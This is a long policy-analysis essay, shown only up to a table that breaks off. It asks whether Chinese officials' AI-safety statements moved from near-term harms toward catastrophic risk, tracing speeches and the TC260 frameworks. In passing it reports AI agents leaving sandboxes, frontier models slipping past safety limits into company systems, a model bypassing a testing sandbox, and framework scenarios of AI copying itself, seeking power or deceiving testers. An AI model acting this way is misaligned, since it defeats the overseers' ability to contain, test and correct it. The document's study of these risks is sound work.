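# Has China's official discussion of AI safety shifted from near-term harms to catastrophic and existential risk?

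## The question, the vocabulary and who speaks for China

The Chinese government began regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 2020s. Its first rules covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and, from August 2023, generative services such as chatbots. The officials behind them worried mainly about politically sensitive content, data security and social stability. Since about 2023, Chinese officials have also named larger dangers: AI systems that escape human control, AI-aided weapons and threats to human survival. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

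Whether the emphasis has changed has no good yes-or-no answer, because different officials tell different audiences different things. Statements from just three days in September 2026 could be selected to support either answer. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on six risks of AI. In the summary in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」*, threats to political security come first, and loss of human control has no heading of its own. The next day the national standards committee on cybersecurity, TC260, issued its third yearly catalogue of AI risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for research into shared norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks". Also on 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that spreading "threat narratives" would only hinder global AI governance, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas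 de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). A day later, in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control.

### One word for safety and security

Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers keep apart. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows a distinction in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings and security concerns the harm its surroundings do to it. A self-driving car whose sensors perform poorly poses a safety risk, while one that a hacker can take over remotely poses a security risk. In Chinese both are *anquan* risks, and the same word appears in the names of the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the engineering standards for "functional safety".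 Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, wants scholars to write *anbao* (安保) for security but would leave the names of laws and standards unchanged.

In politics, *anquan* has a broader meaning. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that it can mean anything from protecting AI models against hackers to keeping sensitive political topics out of their answers. TC260 even counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as an *anquan* risk inherent in AI.

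Official English translations render *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". Chinese officials constantly pair "development" with *anquan*, and their translators use "security" in that pairing. In the English text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from 2024, TC260 promises "equal emphasis on development and security" and, in the same passage, the prevention of "AI safety risks". The Chinese text uses *anquan* in both phrases. The word also appears in the committee's own name, where it is translated as part of "cybersecurity".

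Senior leaders have also said for years that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". The word "controllable" does not specify who should control what. Sheehan reads the older uses, from their context, as referring to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. An English reader may instead take the phrase as a promise about how machines will behave. That reading fits better with Guo's repeated use of the phrase in September 2026, in an answer about AI getting out of control.

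The most disputed phrase comes from the Communist Party's Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy. The Party's translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal version is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Since the grammar doesn't show which sense of *anquan* the leaders meant, Sheehan looks at the neighbouring items. The clause is in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety, while AI-generated content comes up in another section. This placement suggests that the leaders meant large-scale accidents and threats to the public. Interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville 2024), Sheehan added that until recently Party leaders had mostly used AI *anquan* to mean ideology, political stability and content.

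Some translators use both "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, as in the title of ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Chinese companies did much the same with a pledge they signed in December 2024, whose English version has "AI safety and security" where the Chinese has only *anquan*.

### Four sizes of risk

Near-term harms are those that AI systems already cause or could soon cause, such as bias, privacy breaches, illegal content, fraud, emotional dependence and job loss. Systemic risk is the risk that AI disrupts whole systems, such as infrastructure, finance, the labour market or social order, rather than harming only individual users. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, for example through AI-aided weapons or cyberattacks. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to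 shape its future.

Loss of control describes a cause of harm rather than its size, so it does not belong on this scale. It means AI acting against human intent in ways people cannot stop, and it ranges from one misbehaving software agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction) to a system that seeks power.

TC260 sorts risks by origin: flaws in the technology itself, harm from its use, and knock-on effects on society. As a result, biased algorithms and models that deceive their testers both appear under "inherent" risks. TC260 addresses the scale of risks separately, in a principle that calls for timely action against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and "human survival and development".

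Several risks, including cyberattack, belong to more than one class. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries, which is a present harm. Using the same skills to attack a power grid would be a systemic risk and, if the attack were severe enough, a catastrophe. TC260 also describes an AI agent that is given a legitimate task and decides by itself to attack a computer system.

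Job loss can be a near-term harm, as when one clerk is dismissed, or a systemic risk, depending on its extent. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes TC260's 2025 catalogue on a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor", which is a systemic risk.

Misbehaving agents are the hardest to classify as either a near-term or a catastrophic risk. In October 2026 a research group reported that agents on Tencent's cloud service had left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and had tried 2,818 times to fetch data from a mapping service. They were looking for things like the entrances of parks and zoos, and mostly failed. Lianhe Zaobao's headline, *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为*, used the word *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". TC260 uses the same word for a principle that covers both unruly agents and the demand that AI always stay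 under human control. The frequency of *shikong* in Chinese texts is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone fears extinction.

### Who speaks, and with what authority

The Party centre (Xi, the Politburo and the Central Committee) sets the direction, usually in a few general words, and leaves ministries to work out what follows. Sheehan told Colville that until mid-2023 AI regulation was largely a matter of managing public opinion, which the leadership could leave to a regulator. Since then the top bodies have treated AI as a question of national power and involved themselves more directly. The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns Party policy into government work. At a meeting on 16 October 2026 it called for coordinating development and *anquan* and for holding the AI "*anquan* bottom line".

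The lead regulator of AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Companies must register generative AI services with it and pass its assessments before launch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. That helps explain why the CAC's rules focus so heavily on content. The industry ministry handles industrial policy and technical standards, the state security ministry handles espionage and threats to the state, and the public security ministry polices networks. The foreign ministry explains China's position to the world, but it lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the others. Its statements are good evidence of what China wants foreigners to hear, but weaker evidence of what Chinese companies have to do.

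Asia Society sees an "expertise-authority gap" in this arrangement and a similar one in Washington. In China, no single body both specialises in testing the most advanced models and has the power to act on the results.

Two technical bodies hold much of the expertise. TC260 works under the CAC's guidance and drafts standards and the yearly catalogues. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* counts 26 institutes, universities and companies among the drafters of the 2026 edition. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry. Its reports are not government policy, but officials can help write them. ChinAI found that the 2025 report's four authors included people from the industry and public security ministries.

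Among advisers, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) singles out Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; and Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council. Sheehan argues that senior academics carry more weight in Chinese policy debates than in American ones, where company executives dominate. Yao and Xue both put their names to a 2023 paper that warned of the "marginalization or extinction of humanity", but they did so as scientists, and their view doesn't commit any ministry. Most expert writing is less alarming. In CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University writes that experts usually study the technology, identify its gains and risks, and recommend measures that fit existing policy goals.

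State media articles vary in how closely they reflect official views. When the news agency Xinhua reports a minister's words, they carry the minister's authority. A commentary in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Committee, is a strong hint at the Party's thinking. A guest article by a scientist mainly shows that the editors found the view acceptable.

Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, arranges Chinese policy in layers from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. Extended to reports and articles, the ladder looks like this:

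| Kind of text | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress | Binds everyone it covers | Data Security Law (China has no general AI law) |
| Regulation | CAC, often with other agencies | Binds the services it covers | 2023 measures on generative AI |
| National standard | Standards bodies such as TC260 | Often voluntary on paper, but regulators may require it for approval | Basic requirements for generative AI services |
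| Framework | TC260 | None | The yearly catalogues of AI risks |
| Research report | CAICT and other institutes | None | CAICT's 2025 governance report |
| Article or commentary | Ministers, advisers, editors | None | Chen Yixin's six risks |

A document's political weight can differ from its legal force. A plenum decision creates no legal duty for companies, but Ng ranks such documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks because the whole bureaucracy has to respond to them. Chen's article is an opinion piece, but it carries political weight because Chen runs the state security ministry.

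### Six tests of a change in emphasis

A new phrase in an official text may mean a great deal or very little. Six questions help to tell which.

1. Is the risk named at all? The first explicit scenario of a future loss of control in a Chinese AI safety framework dates from September 2024, according to The Straits Times. Naming costs little, so this is the easiest test to pass.
2. How specifically? Xi's sentence about human control would fit a faulty chatbot as well as a superhuman machine. In its 2024 scenario TC260 spelled out the steps: a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power.
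3. How high does it rank among other risks? CAICT has acknowledged the danger of losing control over very advanced AI, but it gives the problem medium-to-low priority because it thinks it unlikely in the near term, the newsletter AI Safety in China reports. In a standard on generative AI that the CAC released in 2025, the China Media Project found 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top.
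4. Who names it? On 30 September 2026 the scientist Zeng Yi warned of "catastrophic risks" in a newspaper of the Central Party School, as Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, relates. Party officials read that paper, so the venue matters, but the warning remains Zeng's own.
5. Does an obligation follow? In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a binding regulation on AI companions, described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). By contrast, when TC260 advised developers in February 2024 to watch for deception and self-replication in their models, it set no concrete tests, Ng notes.
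6. Does the state accept a cost? In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed to ban exports of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, which could cost Chinese firms sales abroad.

The last question is the most informative, but its answer is also the easiest to misread. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly regards strong cyber capabilities as strategic assets worth keeping at home. If that is the main motive, the export ban is poor evidence of concern about catastrophe. There is also a long-standing argument against giving up much for safety. Sheehan cites an old Party saying that Chinese policy advisers like to repeat: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

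### Addition and displacement

A real change can be either addition or displacement. Suppose a regulator lists ten AI risks, all of them near-term harms. If the next edition keeps those ten and adds five catastrophic risks, the change is addition. The near-term share falls from 100 to 67 per cent, which could be reported as a turn to catastrophic risk, although the regulator has dropped none of its earlier concerns. Displacement would mean replacing five of the original ten entries with the five catastrophic risks, so that half the list is catastrophic and five earlier concerns are gone.

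The list alone may not show what happens in practice. If the regulator keeps all fifteen entries but moves most of its inspectors to the five new ones, the new entries have displaced the old ones in its work, even though none were removed from the list. If it still enforces rules against only the old ten, the new entries haven't changed enforcement. A list can also grow because someone has split an old entry into three.

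Some of the newer risks in the discussion are not catastrophic. At a Beijing seminar in July 2026, Wang Wei, chief operating officer of the social media platform Weibo, said that people used to think of AI risk as inaccurate and biased content, but that the effects now went further. Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident* identifies these further effects as the erosion of social trust and disorder in public opinion. Both are systemic risks and close to what Chinese censors have always worried about.

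## Speeches and plans of leaders and ministers, 2017 to 2026

### The list of 2017

China's official list of AI risks predates ChatGPT and from the start covered more than inaccurate or biased content. In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan warned that AI could change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, violate privacy, and challenge the norms of international relations. It promised to anticipate and prevent risks, and to minimise them, so that AI would develop in a "safe, reliable and controllable" way.

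In another passage, the drafters told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The plan therefore included a long-term risk from the start, but it was a moral one, and the drafters did not describe AI escaping human control.

Xi spoke about AI in October 2018 at a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. At these sessions an expert lectures, Xi gives a speech and state media publish a summary. He asked for more work on assessing and preventing AI's potential risks, and repeated that the technology must be safe, reliable and controllable.

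On 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for developing "general AI", building an environment for innovation and taking care to prevent risks, which it did not name. The Chinese term for general AI (通用人工智能) can mean a machine with the full range of human abilities or a model with many uses. The call was one sentence in the readout of a meeting on the economy, among instructions for modernising industry, so the leaders first presented general AI mainly as a technology to develop.

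### AI joins the public safety agenda, 2024 and 2025

In March 2024 foreign minister Wang Yi named safety as one of three principles for AI. He spoke of ensuring human control, making AI easier to interpret and predict, and managing its risks, according to *AI Safety in China #12*, a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. That month's government work report, in which the premier sets out priorities for the coming year, did not mention AI safety.

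In its Third Plenum decision of July 2024, the Central Committee listed AI among the strategic industries that the state should promote and put the much-debated clause on AI oversight under public security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of that year, counts cybersecurity and natural disasters among the concerns listed near the clause. Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, co-edited the official study materials on the decision. According to Ng, they explained the clause as forward-looking prevention and as minimising risk as far as possible. Both phrases come from the 2017 plan, although the decision had given AI safety a new place among the state's duties.

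Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and a member of the Standing Committee, called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a term for a likely danger that people neglect, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Concordia AI considers this significant because top officials rarely use the term, and because concrete government action has accompanied its earlier uses in finance. But Ding was warning about rivalry between countries, and such a warning also supports China's complaints about American export controls. Ding did not mention any specific technical failure or say how many people might be harmed. In the same speech, Ding compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate on a highway with confidence, and said that AI must not become a "game for the rich".

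Five weeks later, the leadership took two steps at home that drew less foreign attention. A revised National Emergency Response Plan, released on 25 February, added AI safety to the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. On 28 February the Politburo held a study session on public safety, where Xi grouped AI with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity. Neither text describes a scenario in which AI escapes control. They are still better evidence of a change than the Davos speech, because an emergency plan gives officials tasks to carry out.

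The change did not reach the government's main economic document, the work report. In March 2025, Li Qiang added large models and "embodied AI" (AI in robots and other physical machines) to the report's goals for industry but again left out AI safety. Only the economic planning agency, in a separate report, mentioned building safety and ethics into AI research and applications. This was the first time one of its yearly reports had done so.

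On 15 April 2025 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on national security in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. AI was the only technology that Chen named in a paragraph on technological change. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, the paragraph first discussed AI's explosive growth, then advanced countries' attempts to block latecomers, and then the risk that new technologies could reshape civilisation, global power and social governance. On 25 April the Politburo held its first study session devoted to AI since 2018. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist who later warned publicly about self-improving AI, gave the lecture.

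In Concordia AI's account of that session, Xi began with development, calling for China to achieve self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, use its large stock of data and complete industrial system, and support AI companies through taxes, procurement and finance. He then said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase Concordia AI had not found in any earlier Chinese government statement on AI, and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Concordia AI regards these as among the most specific safety mechanisms in a high-level document up to then. That is fair compared with the 2018 session or the Third Plenum, but the 2017 plan had already called for monitoring and early warning of AI risks, so the new element was emergency response. Xi didn't say which emergencies the system was for, and the readout doesn't mention generative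 AI, general AI or any other particular kind of AI. Xinhua's English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), gives the aim as growth in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

Li Qiang opened WAIC, the yearly AI conference in Shanghai, on 26 July 2025. He said that AI's risks were attracting wide attention, that the world needed more agreement on balancing development and safety, and that humans should always control AI. He also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation and promised help for poorer countries. Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, found the message very similar to Li's 2024 speech (*Special Edition*, 2025). The full remarks, which the government never published, covered some of these subjects in more depth than the official summary.

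### The 15th Five-Year Plan

Officials now cite the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 as the framework for both development and safety. In its recommendations for the plan, adopted in October 2025, the Central Committee first called for spreading AI through research, industry, culture, welfare and government under the "AI Plus" programme. It then called for stronger AI governance through laws, policies, norms for applications and ethical guidelines, the same four instruments that Xi had listed in April. In the chapter on national security, it also included AI among newer fields, such as data, biology and space, where China should build up its security capacity. It described no AI accident or attack in either passage.

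Officials have drawn different priorities from the same plan. Wu Dong, chief engineer of the CAC, told a conference in November 2025 that China would continue to prioritise AI development in the plan period (Li Jing, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*, 2025). In a September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, instead presented better AI governance as a way to carry out the plan's reforms of the national security system. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) summarised the essay with that argument.

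### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

In January 2026, Xi spoke of technology getting out of control at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. In June, Li Qiang told a business forum in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, and also mentioned disruption to jobs, security threats and ethical lapses. OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), the source for Li's remarks, is a summary written by AI, so it is weak evidence of his exact words or the order in which he made these points.

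Xi's speech at WAIC on 17 July is much better documented. The full text was published, whereas only summaries of his remarks on AI at Politburo sessions had been released. It was also his first in-person appearance at the conference. The official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), begins with four questions, the first of which is "How to get along with thinking machines?" Four proposals follow. The first is about openness, innovation and industrial growth, the second about risk, the third about the diversity of civilisations, and the fourth about global governance and help for developing countries.

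In the second proposal, Xi asked governments to take seriously "the various types of inherent and secondary risks that AI may trigger" (others translate "secondary" as "derivative"). He called on them to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent abuse, and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He then turned to American policy without naming the United States, and opposed stretching the concept of national security to put one country's security above that of others. Near the end, after announcing 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

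Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The Chinese wording is a little stronger than the English, because it requires the measures to be improved more promptly as AI advances faster. The foreign ministry left the sentence out of its English readout, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), but kept the one on human control. The ministry also cut the phrase about AI as a "trusted tool", so it may have simply been shortening the text.

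Xi gave no examples of inherent or secondary risks. The two terms match two of the three classes of risk in TC260's catalogues (flaws in the technology and knock-on effects on society). Arcesati thinks they could reflect greater worry about AI that behaves unpredictably. But in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), published two days later for Chinese readers, the state news agency Xinhua described both as more familiar problems of ethics, data security and regulation. The article warns of biased algorithms that widen the digital divide, recommendation feeds that trap people in a narrow view of the world, and misuse of data. It gives half a sentence to AI that gets out of control and turns against human well-being, as something China's risk management should prevent. On this reading, Xi added loss of control to an established list of risks without removing any.

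"Human control" is as ambiguous as the older word "controllable". Arcesati points to an essay, published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech, that used "human control" broadly to include preserving people's judgement and power. A person who lets a chatbot make every decision would have lost control in that sense, even if the chatbot worked exactly as its makers intended.

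Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that in earlier speeches, leaders tended to put safety last or give it only a dutiful mention, whereas Xi made it the second of four points in his WAIC speech. Xi had also given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before. The change from 2025 is smaller than Lu suggests, since Xi had already discussed safety after development and before international cooperation at the April 2025 study session. He put growth first in both speeches. At WAIC he valued China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Ding had made a similar comparison with a car and its brakes.

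### Wang Lihong on models that leave the sandbox

On 1 September 2026 an official of the CAC described loss of control as something that had already happened. Wang Lihong is deputy head of the agency's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, several ranks below a minister, and spoke at a press conference covered in Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Wang listed five challenges:

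1. Flaws in the technology: opaque algorithms, errors caused by tiny changes in the input, and bias from training data.
2. Control over models: frontier models can find weaknesses in software, and some had got past sandboxes and safety limits during tests and entered real companies' systems without permission.
3. AI agents: once AI carries out tasks, the danger moves from harmful content to harmful action. Attackers could hijack agents with deep access to a computer, such as the popular open-source tool OpenClaw.
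4. Misuse and social effects: illegal content, easier access to ethically risky work in biology and genetics, and falling demand for traditional labour.
5. "Technological hegemony": export controls, misleading test reports that discredit other countries' models, and the use of training data to promote a country's own values.

Wang's second item, unlike anything in the leaders' speeches, refers to actual incidents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that Wang called for particular vigilance about such models. The incidents Wang described took place at "several tech giants", which the Global Times report does not name. A Chinese model had shown similar behaviour in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, according to NDTV.

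Much of the rest of the list covered older concerns. Bias was listed before runaway models, and the fourth item covered both illegal content and employment. The biology risk Wang mentioned was a violation of research ethics, which is much milder than an engineered pandemic.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Twelve days later Chen Yixin published a far more political list in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages. The essay opens with Xi's instructions on AI, which Chen arranges under eight headings. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, the first three are AI's place as a strategic industry, a development policy with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline, and the well-being of all humanity. Chen then turns to the risks. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives them in this order:

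1. *Political security.* Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and armies of bots to spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare". This directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security.
2. *Cyberattack.* AI finds weaknesses in software on an industrial scale and can link them into automatic attacks, which endangers critical infrastructure. Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
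3. *Espionage and leaks.* Foreign agencies use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information, while careless Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign AI products. Open-source agents can leak data or fall under remote control.
4. *Monopoly.* Certain countries invoke national security to restrict exports, dominate standards and build closed systems, and so divide the world's AI industry.
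5. *Social governance.* Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may worsen existing bias, companies may abuse personal information, responsibility for automated decisions is unclear, and the law lags behind.
6. *War.* AI is changing how armies gather intelligence, choose targets and make decisions, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Chen thus lists regime security first. In Chinese official usage, "political security" means above all the security of Party rule, and Chen names the political system and its ideology alongside it. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Chen's first proposal is also about the regime, calling for the Party's overall leadership to be upheld. It is followed by better coordination, a platform for supervising AI safety, research on chips and other core technology, and, last, international cooperation.

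Five of Chen's six risks come from a rival or an enemy: a propagandist, a hacker, a spy, a monopolist or an opposing army. The remaining risk, fifth on the list, is mainly about unintended harm to Chinese society. It covers nearly everything a 2017-style list would have included under ethics and privacy, but job loss, the first item in the State Council's plan, is missing from Chen's six. Cyberattack and war could both lead to catastrophe, but Chen discusses them as dangers to China's infrastructure and military position. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* likewise finds that Chen sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

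The word *shikong* (loss of control) does not occur in JRJ's text of the six risks. Wang Lihong had spoken of frontier models that got past their testers, while Chen treated the same class of models as weapons in foreign hands. The difference fits their jobs, since a cybersecurity regulator has to think about systems that malfunction and the head of an intelligence service looks for adversaries. Even so, the omission means that the leadership's new phrase had not become one that every senior official repeats, because Chen wrote two months after Xi's speech and devoted a whole section to Xi's instructions on AI.

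### Which content was new, and for whom

The slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" is nearly useless as a sign of change. The State Council used it in 2017, and Xi used it in 2018 and 2025. China Daily (2025) reported that cyberspace and justice officials used it in November 2025 when calling for legal "red lines and high lines". Concordia AI took Chen's use of the slogan in the April 2025 *Qiushi* essay as a hint of concern about loss of control, which is a generous reading because the slogan was already eight years old.

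The table separates such familiar language from what each speaker or body added.

| Statement | Familiar content | New content | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo, April 2023 | Prevent risks | General AI as a goal | Domestic |
| Third Plenum, July 2024 | Forward-looking prevention | AI oversight as a public security task | Domestic |
| Ding Xuexiang, January 2025 | Fair access, a central role for the UN | Unchecked competition as a "gray rhino" | Foreign |
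| Politburo, April 2025 | Safe, reliable, controllable; early warning | "Unprecedented" risks; emergency response | Domestic |
| Li Qiang, July 2025 | Balance of development and safety | A global AI cooperation organisation | Foreign and domestic |
| Xi Jinping, July 2026 | Monitoring, warning, emergency response | Measures against loss of control of AI | Foreign and domestic |
| Wang Lihong, September 2026 | Bias, illegal content, jobs | Real cases of models leaving test environments | Domestic |
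| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Hostile forces, leaks, Party leadership | American frontier models as a threat to infrastructure | Domestic |

Leaders first spoke of human control to foreign audiences. Wang Yi did so in 2024 and Li Qiang in 2025, both on occasions that the foreign press attends, while the work reports of those two years did not mention AI safety. The phrase may have been meant mainly for foreigners, but it has since reached Chinese audiences too. Xinhua's Chinese commentary used Xi's words on human control as a section heading, and state television carried Wang Lihong's remarks to the Chinese public.

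State media also change the emphasis when they present domestic texts abroad. Chen's first risk was the threat to the political system. China Daily's English report, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), has a subheading about technology outpacing the law, which is part of his fifth risk. Foreigners who read only the headlines would have seen a regulator's concern about legislation rather than the security chief's warning about subversion that Chinese readers saw in the original.

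### Whether any leader has spoken of extinction

None of these leaders and ministers mentions human extinction in the published texts. Li Qiang's unpublished remarks of 2025 leave a small gap in that record. The closest official language comes from below their level, in an expert commentary, cited by NDTV, on the CAC's website about loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival. Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

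Foreign advocates sometimes read too much into Xi's sentence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers extinction from AI likely, collected encouraging Chinese statements in a memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo introduces the WAIC speech as a warning "that AI could escape human control". Xi asked for measures to prevent a loss of control, which implies that it could happen, but he did not say how it might happen, how likely it was or what would follow.

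## The AI Safety Governance Frameworks of 2024, 2025 and 2026 compared

In September 2024, experts working under the CAC's guidance described one way AI might escape human control, which Xi did not do in July 2026. Their scenario is one of the 26 risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), and the committee has issued a new edition every September since. The three editions are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the Chinese record because the same committee publishes them all, under the same regulator and on the same subject. A change between editions is therefore less likely to come from a change of speaker or occasion.

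### Authors, audience and legal force

The CAC guides the work and TC260 publishes the result, but different bodies have organised the drafting. CNCERT-CC, the national response centre for computer emergencies, organised the drafting of version 2.0 in 2025, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors thanked in the document. The release notice for version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), instead names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technical support centre. Some differences between the editions may therefore reflect the change in drafters as well as changes in thinking.

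TC260 presents each edition during China's yearly Cybersecurity Week, which Sheehan and Singer take as a sign that the catalogue is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. China brought a different AI initiative to the UN General Assembly, which met a week after the 2025 release. There is also some evidence of a foreign audience. TC260 publishes official English translations, and it wrote version 1.0 to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic programme. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a day after the release of 3.0, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it to reporters who had asked about American researchers' warnings. Still, Sheehan and Singer's reading is more convincing, because the text includes pages of detail on data labelling and software permissions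 that would be unusual in a document written for diplomacy.

No company has to follow the frameworks. Geopolitechs calls version 1.0 a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview reprinted by 杭州网, a presenter for the state broadcaster CCTV made the same point about version 3.0. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, replied that regulators could still measure companies against it, and that companies which follow it would win more trust from their users.

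The frameworks create no duties, but an entry in one can be an early sign of a later requirement. Sheehan and Singer compare them to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and rules much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading AI risks.

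### The three classes of risk

TC260 distinguishes between *inherent*, *application* and *derivative* risks. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology, such as a model inventing facts. Application risks are harms from its use, such as fraud or cyberattacks. Derivative risks are knock-on effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs or the electricity that data centres consume.

Version 1.0 had only the inherent and application classes, with 13 entries in each. TC260 added the derivative class in 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from the office of Europe's standards expert in China. Geopolitechs mistakenly describes all three classes as part of version 1.0. The 2024 edition listed changes to employment and AI that becomes uncontrollable together under "ethical risks", the last group of the application class. In 2025 TC260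 moved job replacement to the derivative class, which also covers pressure on energy and resources, the amplification of bias, and threats to education and innovation.

The 2026 edition also classifies escape from human control as a derivative risk. In the introduction to the catalogue, TC260 mentions AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and adds that AI might even break away from human control. The document's most extreme outcome is therefore in the same class as carbon emissions and a different class from cyberattacks.

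SESEC also reports that TC260 introduced a five-level risk scale in 2025, ranging from low to "extremely serious." A system's level depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. OhmyNews reports a five-level scale in the 2026 edition too. The scale rates particular systems and their uses, so it doesn't rank bias in general against loss of control. Sheehan and Singer say it is a key open question which of the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 take priority. They expect control of political content to remain the top priority, because it has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules.

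### Eleven risks in three editions

The table tracks eleven risks across the editions. Its 2025 entries rely on Sheehan and Singer, SESEC, Geopolitechs, The Straits Times and Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). Its 2026 entries on ideological security and cognitive warfare rely on OhmyNews. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

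| Risk | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | A flaw in algorithms and data, and an ethical risk of systematic discrimination | Amplification of bias becomes a derivative risk | A flaw in algorithms, training data and data labelling |
| Privacy | Collection without consent; leaks | Privacy leakage | Adds personal data hidden in a model's parameters and false statements about individuals |
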